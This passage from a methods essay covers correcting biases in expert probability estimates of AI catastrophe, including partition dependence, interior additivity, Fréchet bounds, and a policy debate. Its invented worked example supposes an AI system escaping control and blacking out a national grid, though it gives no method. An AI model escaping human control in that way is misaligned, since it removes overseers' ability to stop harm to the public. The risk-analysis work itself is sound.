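Most of the reviewers who estimated Carlsmith's premises probably multiplied their answers to get a total, so their totals couldn't serve as a check. An analyst can avoid this by asking the expert for a direct estimate of the total, in writing and with reasons, before showing them a diagram. The expert then estimates each stage, and the analyst multiplies those estimates but doesn't show the result until the end.

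Suppose an expert's direct estimate is 5% and her six stages multiply to 1%. The analyst shows her both figures and asks which of three explanations she accepts:

- There is a 4% chance of catastrophe by a route outside the diagram. She should then be able to describe at least one such route.
- Her stage estimates are too low. If the stages are equally likely, she would have to raise each from about 46% to 61%.
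- Her direct estimate is too high, perhaps because she was thinking of a vivid story or a broader event.

She may accept more than one explanation, or none. The analyst should keep the original figures, because the gap between them is evidence about the effect of the layout.

People don't always reconcile their answers without help, as Hill found with the search planners. When experts do revise their answers, as Tetlock's foxes did, the new figures may be less accurate.

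The first estimate can also anchor the stage probabilities. An expert who has just written 5% might choose stage probabilities that multiply to about 5%. Asking half the panel for the stage probabilities first would show how much the order matters.

### Asking whether it will happen and whether it won't

An analyst can ask some experts how likely a safeguard is to fail and others how likely it is to hold. If the averages are 60% and 55%, they add up to 115%, so at least one wording has distorted the answers. If they are 30% and 55%, they add up to only 85%, which may mean that the experts had little evidence for either answer, as in the cases Macchi and colleagues described.

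However, two answers can add up to 100% and both be badly wrong. The earlier forecaster who believed 1% but answered about 11% would give about 89% to the opposite, so she would pass the test. The answers about whether the farmer would survive his hospital stay also passed, although those about his four more detailed outcomes were far from consistent.

The test therefore works best for finding misunderstandings and neglected evidence. It takes little effort, but each wording needs to go to different people, because someone who remembers their answers to the first can subtract them from 100% to answer the second. This is a limitation of Carlsmith's appendix, in which he reversed his own argument.

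### Testing the catch-all branch

People are especially poor at estimating the "all other causes" branch, so it needs its own procedure. Before showing the tree, the analyst asks each expert to list every route to the harm they can think of. Any route that several experts name but the tree lacks should get its own branch. The experts then estimate the probability of the remaining causes as a separate question, not as the last item on a long form.

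The analyst can also hide a known branch from a randomly chosen half of the panel and see where they put its probability instead. If they put most of it on the other named branches, as in the car experiment, the analyst should doubt the panel's estimate for routes that really are missing.

The test can't supply the correct figure for the catch-all, because somebody already knows about the hidden branch, and experts might be much worse at allowing for a cause nobody has imagined. Adding examples to the catch-all isn't a safe fix either, since typical examples may not change the estimate and unusual ones can lower it. An analyst can at least give the catch-all a range and recalculate the total at both ends. Setting it to zero, as SaferAI's modellers did with their "leak" term, assumes that the list of causes is complete.

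### Correcting the answers with interior additivity

An analyst can estimate how much the layout shifted the answers and then correct for that shift, without changing the questions. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* proposes such a correction.

Suppose A, B and C are three of the exclusive causes of an event, and an expert answers a separate yes/no question about each. Interior additivity holds if adding B to A raises her answer by the same amount as adding B to C:

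P(A or B) − P(A) = P(C or B) − P(C)

"Interior" means that the rule covers only descriptions of events that are neither impossible nor certain. Under the linear formula, every yes/no answer includes the same extra amount, w/2. These extra amounts cancel when the analyst subtracts one answer from another, but they accumulate when the analyst adds separate answers, so the parts sum to more than the whole.

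The analyst can use the excess to estimate the weight on the ignorance prior:

w = 2 × [P(A) + P(B) − P(A or B)]

and then recover the belief behind each answer:

belief = (answer − w/2) / (1 − w)

In a hypothetical example, an expert assumes that an AI catastrophe has happened and estimates the probability of each of four possible causes in separate questions. She gives misuse 30% and an accident 18%, but gives "misuse or an accident" only 38%. Her separate answers add up to 48%, which is 10 percentage points more than her combined answer, so w is 0.2. The analyst then subtracts 10 points from each answer and divides the result by 0.8.

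| Cause | Her answer | Rescaled to add up to 100% | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 58% | 48% | 60% |
| Misuse | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| Accident | 18% | 15% | 10% |
| Something else | 14% | 12% | 5% |
| Total | 120% | 100% | 100% |

Rescaling makes the answers add up correctly but leaves them a third of the way from her beliefs to an equal split. The correction completely removes this pull toward an equal split because these invented answers follow the formula exactly.

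Real answers would be less consistent, so the analyst should ask about several merged pairs. If "loss of control or misuse" gets 78%, the excess is again 10 points, which supports the correction. If the excess varies widely between pairs, interior additivity doesn't hold for this expert and the analyst shouldn't use the formula. Small errors in her answers also affect the correction. If she had given "misuse or an accident" 41% instead of 38%, w would be 0.14, and the corrected figure for "something else" would be 8% instead of 5%.

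In the experiment that introduced the method, the corrected beliefs showed little or no partition dependence. The paper itself describes this evidence as preliminary.

Analysts who use AI models as simulated experts can run the same check. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) tests vision models, which make decisions from images, by comparing the probability they give a merged option with the total they give its members. In base models of every size, the merged option received less than that total on average. Language models that forecast risks may behave differently, but an analyst shouldn't assume they avoid the problem.

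### When one weight doesn't fit

A correction with one fixed weight has limits, because no single weight can explain the business-school students' medians of 60% with two categories and 30% with six. To produce both medians, w would have to be 0.9, and the students would have to believe that Wharton had a 150% chance. However, medians from two groups are only a rough test.

Suleymanov (2025), in *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting*, proposes a different formula. It describes someone who wants to stay close to her beliefs but also prefers not to commit herself:

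answer = belief^λ / (sum of belief^λ over all the branches)

If λ is 1, she reports her beliefs exactly, and if it is 0, she gives every branch an equal share. Unlike the linear formula, this one allows very small answers. With λ at 0.8, someone who believes the chance of catastrophe is 1% answers 2.5% to a yes/no question. The analyst can reverse this by converting the answer to odds and raising them to the power 1/λ. But the result depends heavily on λ. With λ at 0.6, the same answer would give an estimated belief of 0.2%.

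Suleymanov tested the formula on experimental data in which people estimated the results of ten coin flips, with the outcomes grouped in different ways. Using a single value of λ for all groupings improved the overall fit, but it fit some groupings worse than assuming no distortion. He concludes that the pull probably varies between groupings, perhaps because people are more confident about some categories than others.

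The model fitted well when λ could vary, even if all the yes/no questions shared one value. Beliefs recovered from the yes/no answers also improved the model's predictions for the other groupings. These results give some support to corrections that use only yes/no questions. However, coin flips have known probabilities, and experts' confidence could vary more when they judge AI.

An expert's earlier answers can also distort her later ones. In *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016) studied online and workbook surveys about continuous quantities, such as a date or an amount of damage. They model an expert's stated probability as a combination of her belief, a pull towards giving each range equal probability, and two anchors from her previous answers.

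Suppose an expert believes there is a 30% chance that an AI capability will arrive by 2035. The equal share is 50%, and she has just given 60% and 70% to later dates. If her belief has a weight of 0.7 and the other three figures have weights of 0.1 each, she answers

0.7 × 30% + 0.1 × 50% + 0.1 × 60% + 0.1 × 70% = 39%

An analyst who knew the weights could work back from 39% to 30%. To estimate the weights, the analyst needs either many answers from each expert or an assumption that all the experts have the same weights.

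Prava and colleagues applied the model to two sets of expert answers. They found that the amount of bias could depend on the order of the questions and on whether the questions appeared on the same page. Anchoring persisted even with careful questionnaire design, so they argue for correcting the answers afterwards.

### Making shared causes explicit

None of these corrections deals with a cause that affects several stages. To find one, the analyst can ask what would make each stage more likely and look for reasons that appear more than once. Common examples for AI would be fast technical progress or weak governments. The analyst then makes the shared cause the first question in the model, and experts estimate the later stages separately for each answer.

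This method avoids a difficult mental adjustment but requires more questions. A model with six stages and one shared cause that is either present or absent requires 13 answers instead of six. With two such causes, it requires 24 answers for the stages alone, plus the probabilities of the four combinations of causes. Most analysts will therefore have to choose one or two causes and leave the rest out of the model.

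If nobody can say how the stages are connected, the analyst can calculate the lowest and highest totals that their separate probabilities allow. These limits are called Fréchet bounds. For two events,

P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B)

with zero as the lower limit if the left-hand side is negative. If A has a 60% chance and B has a 70% chance, both happen with a probability between 30% and 60%. Independence would give 42%. The upper limit applies if B always happens when A does. The lower limit applies if the 40% of cases without A never overlap with the 30% without B, which together rule out 70%.

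The bounds apply to probabilities estimated for each stage without assuming what happens at the others. Correct conditional probabilities already account for how the stages are related, so multiplying them gives a single answer. An analyst who isn't sure whether experts applied the conditions can use the bounds to see how much ignoring them could change the result.

With many stages, the bounds are often too wide to be useful. Six stages at 60% each give a total probability anywhere from 0% to 60%. The analyst can narrow this range by justifying an assumption about the direction of dependence between stages. If earlier stages never make later ones less likely, the total can't be lower than the product under independence, so the range becomes 4.7% to 60%.

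*Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) extends the idea to models whose inputs are also uncertain. The method divides each input into slices and finds the lowest and highest result for every combination of slices. It then searches for the most and least favourable ways to distribute probability among those combinations.

Iskandar demonstrates this with a decision about how many imported animals to test for disease. One pair of inputs is the infection rate and the cost of an outbreak, and the other describes the test's accuracy. When the model treated the two pairs as unconnected, the probability of an expected loss above 3 million was at most 47.5%. When it allowed any connection between them, the upper limit rose to 52.5%. The lower limit was zero in both cases, so in this example uncertainty about the inputs mattered much more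 than uncertainty about how the pairs were connected.

The search can also require a lot of computing, since twenty inputs with five slices each produce about 95 trillion combinations. Iskandar suggests sampling some of them. The main lesson, which is easier to apply, is that analysts have to defend the assumption of independence rather than treat it as a harmless default.

### An invented model in two layouts

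The following model and all its figures are invented. Before seeing any diagram, an expert gives a 2% probability that, by 2050, an AI system that nobody can shut down will black out a national electricity grid for at least a month.

The first layout is a chain. The expert gives a 60% chance that a sufficiently capable system exists by 2050. Assuming it does, she gives a 20% chance that such a system escapes control, a 25% chance that an escaped system can black out a grid, and a 30% chance that the operators cannot restore power within a month. The product is 0.9%.

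The second layout, which she sees a few weeks later, splits the event by where the system was running when people lost control of it. She gives 1.5% to a blackout caused by a system on its developer's computers, 2% to one on a customer's computers, 1% to a stolen copy and 0.5% to a system anywhere else. These cases don't overlap and cover every possibility, so their total, 5%, should equal the probability of the event.

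The analyst tells her that her estimates from the two layouts differ by a factor of more than five. She realises that she judged the last three stages of the chain separately, although all three depend on whether AI is much better than human defenders at hacking. She gives this a 25% chance, assuming that a capable system exists, and estimates the stages again.

| | AI is much better at hacking (25%) | AI is not much better (75%) |
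|---|---|---|
| A system escapes | 50% | 10% |
| It can black out a grid | 55% | 15% |
| Operators can't restore power in time | 60% | 20% |
| All three | 16.5% | 0.3% |

Her average for each stage is unchanged, but the chain now gives 0.60 × (0.25 × 16.5% + 0.75 × 0.3%), or 2.6%.

For the list, the analyst asks her about one merged category, a blackout caused by a system on either a developer's or a customer's computers. She answers 3.2%, but her separate answers for the two cases add up to 3.5%. The excess of 0.3 points implies that w is 0.006. Subtracting 0.3 points from each of the four answers and dividing by 0.994 lowers the total from 5% to 3.8%. This correction is sensitive to small changes in the merged answer. If she had answered 3.0% instead of 3.2%, the corrected total would have been 3.0%.

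| Method | Probability |
|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 2.0% |
| Chain, first answers | 0.9% |
| Chain with the shared cause | 2.6% |
| List, first answers | 5.0% |
| List after correction | 3.8% |
| Chain, if the last three stages never make one another less likely | 0.9% to 12% |

The geometric mean of the direct estimate and the two revised figures is 2.7%. The analyst could report "about 3%, with 0.9% and 5% from the two layouts before correction, and 2.6% and 3.8% after it". A reader can then see how much of the agreement came from the corrections. The range from 0.9% to 5% isn't a confidence interval, because a mistaken belief about AI's abilities could affect every row.

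An analyst could also keep trying corrections until the layouts agreed. The best protection is to choose the layouts, the merged questions and the method of averaging before seeing any answers.

### Should governments use these numbers?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasts of AI extinction have no sound basis. They see no past event similar enough to base an estimate on. Scientists can partly calculate the risk of asteroid impacts from a reliable theory, but no such theory exists for AI risk. Forecasters are left with personal judgment, and their judgments vary widely. In FRI's tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

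A forecaster's record doesn't show whether to trust their estimates of rare dangers, because someone who greatly exaggerates those dangers could still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. They calculate that telling the two apart would take around a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and around a trillion with another.

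The remedies in this section don't answer that objection, since they mostly test whether an expert's answers are consistent. A forecaster can give the same figure in every layout and still be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and that an unexplained number doesn't count as a reason. They want each forecast to come with a clear account of its method and evidence, but they don't ask forecasters to stop publishing.

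The usual reply is that people who refuse to state a probability still rely on a guess. Suppose a safety rule would cost $1 billion and prevent one in ten of the invented blackouts, each of which would cost $1 trillion. The rule pays for itself if the probability of a blackout is above 1%. A minister who rejects it because it costs too much is acting as though the probability is lower, even if she has never written down a figure. A vivid story, a missing pathway or an old survey median may affect her private guess as much as a published one, but nobody else can check a guess she hasn't stated.

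Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, rather than equally on both sides, and prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. A commenter on their essay agreed with that preference but argued that the risk could also be high, so governments should check that their policies would help in that case too.

An analyst can make both checks without settling on one number. In the invented model, a rule that is justified if the probability is at least 0.5% passes under every layout, and a rule that is justified only at 15% or more fails even at the upper bound. A rule with a 3% threshold passes with the list and fails with the chain, even after both corrections, so the minister would have to decide knowing that the answer depends on how the analyst drew the diagram.
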